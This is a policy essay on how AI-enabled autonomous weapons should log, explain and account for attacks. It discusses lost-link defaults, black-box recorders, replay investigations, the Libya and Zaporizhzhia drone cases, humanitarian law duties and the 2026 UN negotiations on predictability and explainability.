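Familiarity can also lead people to the wrong explanation. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical supply vehicle that keeps following a platoon's sergeant because a quirk in its training makes it favour familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers could easily conclude that it had bonded with the sergeant, like a working dog, and they could predict its behaviour correctly until someone else carried the beacon.

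### When conditions change

People can predict a weapon's behavior from experience as long as conditions resemble those in which they have seen it operate. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that AI failures can depend on context and be hard to anticipate, so a system trained mostly on desert terrain may struggle in jungle. A handler who has seen the weapon operate only in desert might not know which of its behaviors will carry over.

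A handler could have worked with Shaya's radar network for months at its original locations and had good reason to trust it, but its accuracy collapsed at new ones. Experience at the original locations wouldn't have revealed the problem, but Shaya's test with the vehicles blanked out showed that such networks can rely on the ground around the vehicles. A handler who knew this would have doubted the system before taking it anywhere new.

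Experience is also slow to reveal rare failures. If a handler watches 50 independent trials without a mistake, the true error rate could still be almost 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a mistake, all in conditions like those of the mission.

The 2026 papers concede much of this. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood accepts that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system but might also create a false sense of security, and calls for experiments to find out which effect is stronger. Wood and Rebera go further, saying that nobody can set suitable limits without at least a minimal understanding of how a system works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they would be. A commander who lacks that understanding should not use the system.

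Wood and Rebera's default is not to use opaque systems. They treat judgment as a limited resource and would allow an opaque system when a commander would otherwise run out of it. For example, a commander who can handle the present threat but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front might hand over a narrow task, such as intercepting incoming missiles. They acknowledge that choosing the system and its limits also uses up judgment. A commander with little judgment left is in a poor position to make these choices, which is a strong reason to prepare the briefing and a set of cautious default limits well before the crisis.

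The remaining disagreement is mostly about who needs to know why a weapon works. Commanders don't need to understand a neural network, but someone on their side must, and must turn that knowledge into limits a commander can apply. "Use only at the tested locations, because the software partly recognizes the ground" would be enough. Given the reason, a commander can work out that fresh snow at a tested location could also be a problem.

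### When the link fails

If a supervised drone loses its radio link and keeps selecting and attacking targets, it has become autonomous. While the link works, the supervisor's silence could mean that they looked at the target and saw no reason to object, but once the link is lost, they may be pressing the stop button with no effect. Someone therefore has to decide before launch what the drone will do if it loses the link, and the supervisor has to know what they decided.

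Ukrainian units face this problem constantly because of Russian jamming. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that with many of their drones, the operator finds and marks a target, and the drone then tracks it and steers itself until impact, even if the video or control link fails. The Hornet attack drone, for example, can lose its satellite link in a sharp turn or steep dive. The LITAVR drone and the TFL-1, a module that fits various drones, also finish attacks on targets an operator has marked. In Ukraine's Spider's Web operation against Russian airbases in June 2025, drones that lost their signal continued along programmed routes and hit designated targets.

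In these accounts a person still chooses the target, so the drones are closer to homing missiles than to the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia. But the operator's choice goes out of date once the link fails. A tank might cover 50 metres in five seconds, and in five minutes it could go from an empty road into a village. The right response therefore depends on when the link fails and what a person had already decided. These defaults would suit the drone over the road:

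| When the link fails | What a person has decided | Default |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is still searching | Only the area and types of target | Return without attacking |
| The software has selected a target and the supervisor hasn't responded | Nothing about this target | Return without attacking |
| The operator has marked a target and the drone can still see it | To attack this vehicle | Finish within a short time limit |
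| The drone loses sight of the marked target | To attack a vehicle it may no longer be able to identify | Break off without looking for another |

If drones always broke off their attacks when they lost contact, the enemy could stop every attack with a jammer. But if they always continued, jamming would remove human supervision from every drone in the area at once. Letting a drone finish an attack that a person has just approved solves much of the first problem. A commander who wants the drone to keep selecting targets by itself should have to authorize the autonomous mode before launch, with the full briefing that requires.

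Hepworth and colleagues tell a fictional story that shows how these limits can be broken. A commander orders an uncrewed vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital and to report back before taking any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle repeats the mission and its main limits back to the commander, a military practice called a back brief. Later a fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through at first. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once the message arrives. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative within the commander's intentions.

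That may be the right choice for an ambulance, where waiting could kill the patient, but a weapon that loses contact should have tighter limits, because nobody can correct its mistakes. An "advance control directive", which Devitt proposed and Hepworth and colleagues describe, fits weapons better. Like a patient's written instructions for future medical care, it would set out which actions a system may take in a range of foreseeable situations. The back brief is also useful because it can show that someone has entered the wrong area or time, but it can't show that the classifier confuses tractors with tanks.

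The supervisor should see the rule for lost contact before launch and again when it takes effect. An invented display for the drone over the road might read:

> The drone has had no link for 4 seconds. For the next 16 seconds, it may still attack the vehicle you marked, and you cannot stop it. It will turn back if it loses sight of that vehicle.

The supervisor can't use this to call off the attack, but can still radio any friendly troops near the vehicle and tell them to take cover.

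## What a weapon must record, and how an attack is explained afterwards

Suppose the drone over the road destroys a vehicle at 03:12 with nobody watching. By morning, people from the nearest village say it was a tractor with two farmers aboard, while the army believes it was a tank. The vehicle has burned, and the drone blew up with it. Anyone investigating must now rely largely on what the drone, its control station and the commander's staff had already saved.

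### What to save

The entries below are invented.

| Item | Entry for the drone | What investigators can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Thermal video of the whole flight, uncompressed | Whether a person could have seen that it was a tractor |
| Software version | Classifier 4.2, installed 9 May | Whether that version had known faults |
| Mode | Supervised until 03:05, then autonomous, as authorized before launch | Whether anyone could have stopped the attack |
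| Operating limits and who set them | Four kilometres of road, 02:00 to 04:00, tanks only; set by the brigade commander | Whether the attack stayed within the limits, and who has to justify them |
| Scores and thresholds | Tank, 94; attacks above 90 | How close the decision was |
| Rejected alternatives | Three vehicles passed over, with tank scores of 31, 52 and 88 | Whether the software treated similar vehicles alike |
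| What the person saw and did | Last alert at 03:04; supervisor acknowledged it | Whether the supervisor had a reason and a chance to step in |
| Times | Every entry, on one clock | The order of events |

The rejected vehicles are easy to leave out of the record because they were not attacked. But if the rejected vehicle that scored 88 was also a tractor, the software had nearly made the same mistake earlier that night.

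A small difference between clocks can reverse the apparent order of events. If the control station's clock is three seconds ahead of the drone's, a supervisor who pressed stop one second before impact will appear to have pressed it two seconds after.

The entry for operating limits should also refer to the documents they are based on. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that targeting can involve hundreds of people working for months. A log that begins at take-off would leave out the person who reported that farmers don't use the road at night and the person who accepted that report.

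In the recommending mode, the operator's decision helps cause the attack, so the record must include the display exactly as the operator saw it. The raw image might show a trailer that video compression had blurred on the operator's screen, and an investigator with only the raw image could wrongly blame the operator for missing it. The record must also include the operator's reply and how long it took. A log of when each name appeared and when the reviewer approved it would make it easy to settle the dispute over how much time Lavender's reviewers spent on each name.

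In the supervised mode, the supervisor often does nothing, which can mean that they agreed, looked away or lost the connection. The log has to show which alerts appeared, whether the link was working and whether a stop command would still have taken effect. It should also include spoken orders. Central Command and Hawley disagree about why Patriot shot down the Navy F/A-18 in 2003. Records of the radar tracks, the launcher settings and the order to bring the launchers to ready, timestamped by the same clock, could show which account is right.

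In the autonomous mode, no operator can describe the attack from memory, so the record has to contain the whole account. The commander's briefing, limits and reasons should be on record before launch, and the weapon has to record the rest.

### Logs and later stories

A log is what the system stored while it was working, such as the entry "03:12:07, tank, 94". If an officer or a language model writes the next day that the drone recognized the vehicle's turret, that is a story. It may be right, but nothing in the log supports it.

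An explanation written later can be reliable if each part of it comes from a log entry. The inspection rover that Luckcuck and colleagues propose would answer questions this way. Its log keeps the raw sensor data with the belief the software derived from them and the plan that belief triggered. The rover can also attach the image in which it detected an obstacle, so that a person can check whether there was one.

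A complete log requires every part of the machine to send its information to the component that keeps the log. Parts may also communicate directly with each other, as long as they send that component a copy. If a homing sensor steered the weapon for the last three seconds without sending copies, the log would lack the data investigators need most.

The log should include any reasoning that a language model wrote during the flight, but this text proves only what the model wrote, because it can leave out what caused the decision. A report on an attack should therefore mark each statement as logged at the time, calculated afterwards or inferred by a person.

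### Running the attack again

To replay a decision, investigators install the software version that was on the drone, restore its settings, feed in the recorded video and compare the result with the log. If both show "tank, 94", the log is probably accurate and the software behaved as it normally would on those images. If the replay gives "tractor", either the log is wrong or something that affected the drone is missing from the saved inputs.

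Investigators can then change one thing at a time. An invented series might look like this:

| What investigators change | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tank, 94 | The log matches the software |
| They blank out the ground around the vehicle | Tractor, 61 | The label depended on the ground |
| They install the newest version | Tractor, 88 | The update corrects this case |

The second result needs confirmation with real pictures of tractors on other ground, because the network never trained on vehicles surrounded by blank space.

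*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends the idea of varying the record. Its method generates alternative versions of the recorded events and uses them to calculate how much the system influenced the outcome and how intentional its behaviour looks. Cano Córdoba proposes this for determining responsibility when an autonomous system causes unintended harm. The method also requires a model of the surroundings, and errors in that model would carry over into the conclusion.

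Replay can fail if the army has overwritten the old software, which is a serious risk when developers retrain it every few weeks. Keeping the classifier alone may not be enough, because its results can also depend on other programs and on the chip that runs it.

A weapon's record may lack some of the input behind a decision. If a drone tracks a vehicle for 40 seconds and bases its label on all the images from that time, replaying only the last one won't reproduce the decision. In a swarm, each drone's input includes messages from the others, so investigators would need those too.

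Some software also uses random numbers. Suppose it attacks in 620 of 1,000 replays of the same video. Investigators would learn that an attack was more likely than not, but couldn't reproduce the actual decision unless the drone had saved its seed, the number from which a program generates its random sequence. Replays can differ even without random numbers, because a chip that does many sums at once may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The differences are usually tiny, but a score of 90.0001 in flight could become 89.9999 in replay and fall below the threshold for attack.

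Replay also stops working when the new decision differs from the old one. If the updated software would have turned the drone around for another look, there is no recording of what its sensors would have detected, so investigators would have to continue in a simulator.

A perfect replay shows at least part of why the software returned "tank". Investigators still need wreckage, witnesses or other footage to establish whether the vehicle was a tank, because the replay can't show that. It also can't show whether the commander should have sent the drone to that road.

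### The flight recorder as a model

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a later paper from the same line of work, describes a rugged unit that continuously records what the robot senses and does, along with its relevant internal states. Each entry has a date and time, and new data overwrite the oldest. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while those in cars may keep as little as 30 seconds.

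A weapon should record its whole flight, because a drone might select a vehicle four minutes before attacking it. A recording of only the last thirty seconds, which may be enough for a car crash, would miss that selection. A thermal camera with 327,680 pixels, two bytes per pixel and 30 images a second produces about 20 megabytes a second, so a two-hour flight produces about 142 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

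Deciding which internal states to save is harder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that recording the steps of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it made a wrong decision. That is plausible if the robot follows written rules. But a neural network's internal states are millions of numbers, and an investigator could have all of them and still not find a reason a person would recognize. The paper leaves open what to record, how often, for how long and how to protect people's privacy.

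Work on the proposal has since become more practical. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) offers a draft open standard. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which a volunteer wore a robotic frame. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and witnesses, then considered their testimony alongside the black box data. An unsupervised weapon leaves investigators with less testimony to compare with the data. Villagers may have seen the tractor and the explosion, but nobody on the attacking side did.

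The mock investigators asked what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. A safety inquiry asks these questions because it treats the event as an accident. After an attack, investigators also have to ask whether it was lawful and who should be held responsible, so people may have reasons to hide or alter the data.

IEEE 7001, a more general standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets separate transparency levels, from 0 to 5, for different groups, including users, accident investigators and expert witnesses. Separate levels are useful for weapons because a manufacturer could give military investigators everything they need while giving the public nothing.

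### Destroyed, jammed or captured

A recorder on an attack drone would be harder to recover intact than an aircraft's flight recorder, because the drone is designed to explode, often on enemy ground where searchers may not be able to reach it. A recorder strong enough to survive the explosion might be too heavy for a small drone.

The drone could instead transmit part of its record before impact. Over a one-megabit-per-second link, ten minutes of the raw thermal video would take about 26 hours to send. A 100-by-100-pixel cut-out of the vehicle would take 0.16 seconds, and a two-kilobyte entry with the label, scores, mode, position and time would take less than 0.02 seconds. The drone could send the cut-out and the entry as it began its final dive, and the control station would keep them.

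Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that jamming also makes it impossible to verify what drones saw or targeted, even after they strike. That is true if the only record blows up with the drone. A military could reduce the problem by having the drone drop a small memory unit before its dive, or sending a second drone to film the attack and return. Both add expense and weight, and neither always works. But a commander knows before launch whether a weapon will leave a recoverable record, and can avoid using one that won't in places where civilians might be.

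The enemy may capture a record that survives. To prevent them from reading it, the drone can encrypt the record with a public key. Decrypting it requires the matching private key, which stays at headquarters. The enemy might still be able to copy the targeting software, because the drone has to be able to run it.

Hashes can reveal tampering by the drone's own side, which encryption doesn't prevent. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Each log entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so changing an early entry breaks every later link. The army would deposit the hashes of the software, mode and operating limits with an outside body before launch, and the drone would transmit the latest hash during its flight. An officer who later shrank the permitted area on paper, or added a warning to the briefing, would produce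 a file whose hash didn't match. But a matching hash doesn't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything it should have.

### What outsiders could tell about Libya

When nobody releases a record, outsiders have to work from reports and wreckage. The best-known case involves the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. In 2020 Turkey was supporting Libya's Government of National Accord against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had pursued and attacked Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys, and gave the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous systems. The panel added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

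The "or" leaves open whether the Kargu-2 hit anyone, since larger drones might have made all the attacks. Even if the weapon didn't require a connection, it may have had one at the time. The panel cited no source for its sentence about connectivity, and its annex on the Kargu-2 is a single page of graphics. The panel was mainly documenting breaches of an arms embargo, so it mattered that Turkey had supplied the drones, not how anyone had used them.

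The next paragraph mentions "significant casualties". A Verge article in the ICRC's online casebook takes the phrase to refer to Haftar's forces, but in the panel's text it follows a mention of Pantsir air defence systems and seems to refer to them. The article also notes that the panel didn't say outright that the drones had killed people. Schraagen still treats the question as open.

KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 can operate both autonomously and manually, so finding one on the battlefield doesn't show which mode its operators used. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Investigators could have checked that denial against a log, but anyone who produced one would also have confirmed that the drones were there in breach of the embargo.

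Hitoshi Nasu, in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), calls it misguided to debate whether a robot had killed someone, and thinks it matters more whether the drones could comply with the law in the conditions where their users sent them. Retreating soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender, and an attacker must spare those who are. A camera might detect that a soldier has dropped a weapon, but not that a soldier is too badly hurt to drop it. To judge such an attack, investigators would need the video, the limits the commander set, and a record of whether the drone was in autonomous or operator-controlled mode. The mode determines whether they should ask an operator what they saw or a commander what they expected.

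Investigators had better evidence in Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone killed three civilians in July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. It also reports that the computer held terrain images for navigation as well as the unencrypted recognition code. According to Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), air defence commanders first suspected autonomy because of the missing antennas and the Nvidia modules, and further investigation confirmed it.

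The missing antenna is the strongest clue, because an operator can't steer a drone by radio if it can't receive the signal. An AI computer is much weaker evidence, because a drone that carries one may also be flown by an operator. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) describes wreckage with both an artificial vision module and a radio modem that let operators control the drone from up to 150 kilometres away.

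Some of the Zaporizhzhia account remains uncertain. Kramer reports that the drone's target was "most likely" propane tanks, an inference from its code. Meduza's list includes no video from the flight, so it doesn't show whether the drone had picked out a tank before it hit the wall. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that hadn't exploded, but the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians doesn't appear in the Times article. Many outlets have repeated the story, but this adds no independent confirmation. For example, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), published by Semafor, relays the same Times report.

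The public knows this much because Russia left the computer unencrypted and some drones failed to explode. Better military security would have kept most of the evidence from the public.

### Who may see the record

Militaries have a legal duty to investigate suspected violations, and their investigators need the full record, including the software to replay the attack. Manufacturers may resist handing it over. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the companies that build these weapons fiercely protect their trade secrets, and that the text before diplomats in November 2026 gave the companies no responsibility. A military can avoid part of this problem by buying a weapon only if the contract gives investigators access to every version of its software.

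Publishing everything would be dangerous. An enemy could learn which features the classifier relies on, cover those features with netting and copy them onto decoys. Intelligence reports in the file could expose the people who supplied them. Units that expected publication might try to record less.

But with confidential access alone, the bereaved must trust the organization that killed their relatives. Crowe's review of the Vincennes case shows the difficulty, since he headed the same armed forces and mostly excused the captain. An investigator from outside the chain of command, with access to secret material and to the deposited hashes, would be more convincing.

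Much of what families need to know would be of little use to an enemy. Disclosing the time, the mode, whether a person approved the attack and whether it stayed within the limits would reveal almost nothing about how to evade the weapon. The cause of a mistake can often be made public too. The British summary on the Tornado explains why Patriot took the jet for a missile without giving the exact speeds and angles. By contrast, Central Command's summary on the F/A-18 left out the cause of the mistaken track, which was probably what the pilot's family most wanted to know.

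The video is a harder case because it may be both the most sensitive item and the one families can best check. A relative might recognize the tractor. Investigators could show families the footage without giving them a copy, or release it once the army has replaced the software.

For the drone over the road, the army might write to the families:

> At 03:12 on 14 May, our drone destroyed a tractor on the valley road and killed two people. Its software mistook the tractor for a tank. No person looked at the vehicle first, and nobody could have stopped the attack. The brigade commander allowed attacks there because we believed farmers did not use the road at night. An outside investigator has examined the full record and will meet you. We no longer use this software near farmland.

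An army that had saved nothing could still apologize, but it couldn't honestly write the second sentence.

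## What law and military policy require

No treaty in force requires a weapon to explain an attack. The law places its duties on people, who can't carry out most of them without information. For example, a commander can't give someone the benefit of the doubt without knowing that doubt exists. The law may therefore require some explanations indirectly, and in 2026 states argued at length about whether it does.

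### Five duties and the information they need

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined it. Some of its rules still bind them as customary law, which applies whether or not a state has joined a treaty.

Article 50 of the protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether that person is one. A similar rule covers houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilians. Neither rule gives a percentage for how much doubt triggers it. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, revised in 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information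 indicates otherwise.

A classifier's score is a poor measure of this kind of doubt. An operator who saw only "tank, 94 per cent" would have no reason to hesitate, even if the vehicle was a combine harvester. In autonomous mode, somebody has to turn the presumption into a setting, such as holding fire when two labels score almost equally, but that setting works only for doubts the software can detect.

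Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time. An operator can't judge if a second look is feasible without knowing whether the drone has enough fuel for another pass.

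The duty to cancel is hard to apply to the autonomous mode, because nobody is watching who could notice that the vehicle is a tractor. The commander has to deal with that risk before launch. If a radio link was available and a supervisor would probably have caught the mistake, launching the drone without one was arguably itself a failure of precaution.

Courts judge commanders on the information they had at the time, not on what investigators discover later. In the classic case, the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered widespread destruction in northern Norway during the retreat of 1944 because he believed Soviet troops were close behind. He was wrong, but in 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge, finding that he could honestly have concluded from what he knew that the destruction was necessary.

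Under this rule, an operator who approved an attack on a tractor may have acted lawfully if the screen showed good evidence of a tank. But the rule doesn't excuse people who ignore what they could easily have learned. In a 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

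Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine told the UN's expert group in September 2026 that some states that haven't joined the protocol review weapons effectively, while some that have joined don't, according to automatic transcripts of the talks (*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

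Retraining complicates these reviews, because findings about one version of the software may not hold for the next. The group considered a draft that called for states to review changes that affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The final text left this out, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21).

States must also investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. Pakistan and Ukraine both described this duty as customary law. The United States objected to a clause saying that states "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigations, because it considered such mechanisms good practice, not an obligation. The UN transcripts show that Russia wanted to delete the clause because it saw it as interference in states' internal affairs.

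For the drone over the road, these duties call for different information in each mode:

| Duty | Recommending mode | Supervised mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume civilian status in case of doubt | The operator needs the evidence against the label | The supervisor needs the main doubt in time to stop the attack | The commander needs to know which doubts make the drone hold fire and which it can't detect |
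| Take feasible precautions | Whether there is time for another look | When the last chance to stop will come, and whether the link works | Who is likely to be on the road, and whether a supervised attack was possible |
| Judge people on the information they had | What the operator's screen showed | Which alerts appeared, and for how long | What the briefing contained |
| Review the weapon | How often operators refuse wrong recommendations | How often supervisors stop wrong attacks in the time they have | How often the drone errs in the conditions of use |
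| Investigate | The operator's display and reply | The alerts, link status and stop commands | The commander's limits and reasons, and the drone's log |

Most of these entries are facts about the road, how the drone performed in tests, or what people saw and did. None of them has to be a heat map or a written account of the software's reasoning.

### Whether opaque weapons frustrate these duties

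At the September talks, Pakistan argued in detail for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The draft required people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it would be lawful. Pakistan argued that they can do this only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour and that behaviour is consistent. It also said that nobody can establish individual accountability or investigate effectively after an attack unless the system is traceable and explainable.

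A speaker for Utrecht University said that treaties on armed conflict don't list predictability as a separate requirement, but that attackers can't take precautions or weigh the expected civilian harm unless they can foresee what an attack will do.

The American delegation said there should be no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because humanitarian law contains no such norm. It was open to some of the terms if the text explained how they related to distinction, proportionality and precautions. According to 한겨레21, Israel argued that the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack. In Israel's view, the law doesn't require a military to foresee a weapon's own effects before using it, since unexpected things often happen in battle.

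The American and Israeli positions fit the wording of the treaties better. Soldiers have always used weapons they couldn't explain. An artillery officer can use a table showing how widely shells scatter without knowing the chemistry of the propellant.

But that table holds from one battlefield to the next, with corrections for conditions such as wind, while a classifier's error rate may change. Shaya's radar network was far less accurate at new locations. A commander using such a network would need to know this, and the best warning would be that the network works partly by recognizing the ground. The law never mentions this kind of explanation, but it's hard to see how the commander could make a reasonable assessment without it. Testers can provide the explanation, and nobody has to repeat it for every attack.

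Judging people only on the information they had also gives an army a reason not to look for problems. If nobody tests the drone on tractors, no commander can be accused of ignoring the results. The duties to review weapons and verify targets work against this incentive, but neither specifies how much testing is enough.

Pakistan's argument is stronger for traceability than for explainability. Investigators can often establish who set the limits, what the operator saw and whether anyone could have stopped the attack, even if they don't know why the network wrongly classified the target as a tank. They need to know why mainly to decide whether someone should have foreseen the mistake.

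Turkey accepts that individuals can be criminally responsible for international crimes, but considers it unsettled which individual is responsible, and on what facts, when a system identifies and attacks a target without human intervention. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, replied that this difficulty was why the draft included terms such as traceability, predictability and reliability.

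Good records would help establish the facts of a strike, but the law would still be unsettled. Suppose a commander launched a drone knowing there was a 1 per cent chance that it would hit a tractor, and it did. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether knowingly taking such a risk can meet that requirement for a war crime.

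### The Pentagon's directive and NATO's principle

Military policy can require more than the law does, and a government can change its own policy without a treaty. The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09. The latest public version appears to be the January 2023 revision.

The directive's interface rules apply in all three modes. An interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

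These rules address the kind of mode confusion that may have contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. They don't require a display to give the reason for choosing a target, the evidence against that choice or a measure of uncertainty. A screen that read "Automatic mode. Firing at track 4. Press HOLD 4 to stop" could comply.

The transparency requirements mostly concern what staff can audit and explain, so they would help a legal reviewer far more than an operator with two minutes to decide.

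For the autonomous mode, the directive relies heavily on testing. Tests and training must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts, and within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must end the attack or get further input from an operator, so a drone with no radio link must end the attack.

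Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some supervised weapons are exempt, such as those that protect a crewed ship from a sudden or mass attack. The exemption makes sense because these weapons have a narrow task, but it reduces senior scrutiny of systems whose supervisors may have only seconds to intervene.

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including one called "Explainability and Traceability". It calls for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review methods, sources and procedures, and for NATO or its members to check them. The principle doesn't specify who must understand an application, or when. A member could argue that good documentation satisfies it, even if a drone's operator sees only a label. Grouping explainability with traceability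 also makes it easy to miss that a drone can log a decision perfectly even when nobody can explain it.

All the allies accepted this principle, but in Geneva the United States had "serious concerns" about a clause that used the same terms. Each ally applies the principle for itself, which makes it easier to accept than wording that might end up in a treaty.

### The 2026 UN negotiations

The group of experts had three years to agree on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. It works by consensus, so one determined state can block a text. The clause on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability changed several times in its last three months:

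| Version | What it called for |
|---|---|
| Draft of 5 June | Adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons |
| Chair's suggestions of 11 August | The same four qualities without "adequately", and predictable effects as well as predictable operation |
| Revised draft of 3 September | Predictable, reliable and traceable weapons, with "adequately" restored and "explainable" removed |
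| Final report of 4 September | None of the four qualities by name, only that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects |

Much of the argument took place on 2 September, when Russia said it still didn't understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms without them. India and Israel also found terms such as explainability and traceability unclear, according to 한겨레21.

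The complaint that "explainable" is too vague has some merit. Common tests of how faithfully an explanation reflects a system's decision process can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a state that promised "explainable" weapons wouldn't know which test to use. But the law of armed conflict already depends on vague words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which armies apply without numerical definitions.

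Turkey objected mainly to the removal of "adequately". Its delegate said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for learning systems, and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, including one operated by people. In an exchange that 한겨레21 dates to 3 September, Pakistan replied that it agreed absolute predictability was unattainable and wasn't seeking it, but that systems still had to be predictable. The two positions were close, and a word such as "adequately" could have satisfied both. France, Japan and Singapore also wanted a qualifier.

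Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended attacks. It argued that people responsible for a system can better find and reduce bias if they understand how it reaches its results. This is a good argument for explanations during development, when engineers can still change the software, but a weaker one for explanations during an engagement, when the operator can't retrain the system.

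Britain suggested "sufficiently predictable" and wanted a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. This usefully named who needs the explanation, but it left out investigators and the people harmed. Britain also proposed dropping "traceable", saying the term usually means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, data and decision logic, which is close to explainability. Merging the two could weaken the case for keeping records, since engineers might understand a drone well and still have no log of what it did on a particular night.

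Australia's proposal would have required systems to be predictable and explainable enough "to inform the human judgment". It may have been the most useful proposal, because people could apply its standard in each mode. An operator would need enough information to approve or refuse a target, and a commander would need enough to decide whether to launch an unsupervised drone.

The next morning the chair circulated a revised draft that kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable", the opposite of what Britain had suggested. Chile and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots objected that afternoon. According to the UN transcript, the chair had also changed a requirement that people understand these weapons into one that the weapons "can be understood", because understanding is difficult to ensure. This is a real concession, since a drone's engineers may understand it thoroughly while the commander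 who launches it knows almost nothing about it.

A University of Nottingham speaker then offered the definitions that Russia had said were missing. The UN transcript gives them roughly as follows:

- **Traceability:** recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- **Reliability:** the probability that the weapon functions correctly and has the anticipated effects.
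- **Predictability:** being able to anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance reliably in foreseeable conditions of use.
- **Explainability:** understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use.

The speaker said that engineers and regulators already use these terms in AI and robotics, including in binding laws. The definition of traceability is clear enough to put in a contract. The definition of reliability leaves out the conditions of use, although a weapon's accuracy can fall sharply at a new location. The definition of explainability doesn't mention causes, so someone might meet it by knowing that the drone often labels half-hidden vehicles as tanks, without knowing why.

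States finished the text in a closed meeting on the evening of 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report contains none of the four terms, according to 한겨레21 and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch says Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. References to design, development and ethics also disappeared, and the scope narrowed from all international law to humanitarian law.

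Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who attended the session, told 한겨레21 that the change weakens the basis for tracing what went wrong after an accident. The change doesn't cancel any existing duty, however, and the Utrecht speaker had argued that much of the substance could be kept without the four words. For instance, a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate would cover predictability, and clauses on testing would cover reliability.

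But 한겨레21 reports that states also cut the draft's ban on using an autonomous weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. The United States called the ban unclear and a duplicate of another paragraph, while Israel wanted to keep only the part about limiting effects. Austria replied that the ban had been in the text for a long time, that no delegation had objected before, and that it fully reflected existing law. Losing it may matter more than losing the four terms, because it would have barred commanders from using a weapon if they didn't know enough about its effects.

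The Utrecht speaker thought traceability was the quality least covered elsewhere in the text, and so proposed a sentence saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, good enough to review how a weapon had functioned. That sentence would be worth reviving in later negotiations, because diplomats can check whether an army keeps logs without first agreeing on what counts as an explanation.

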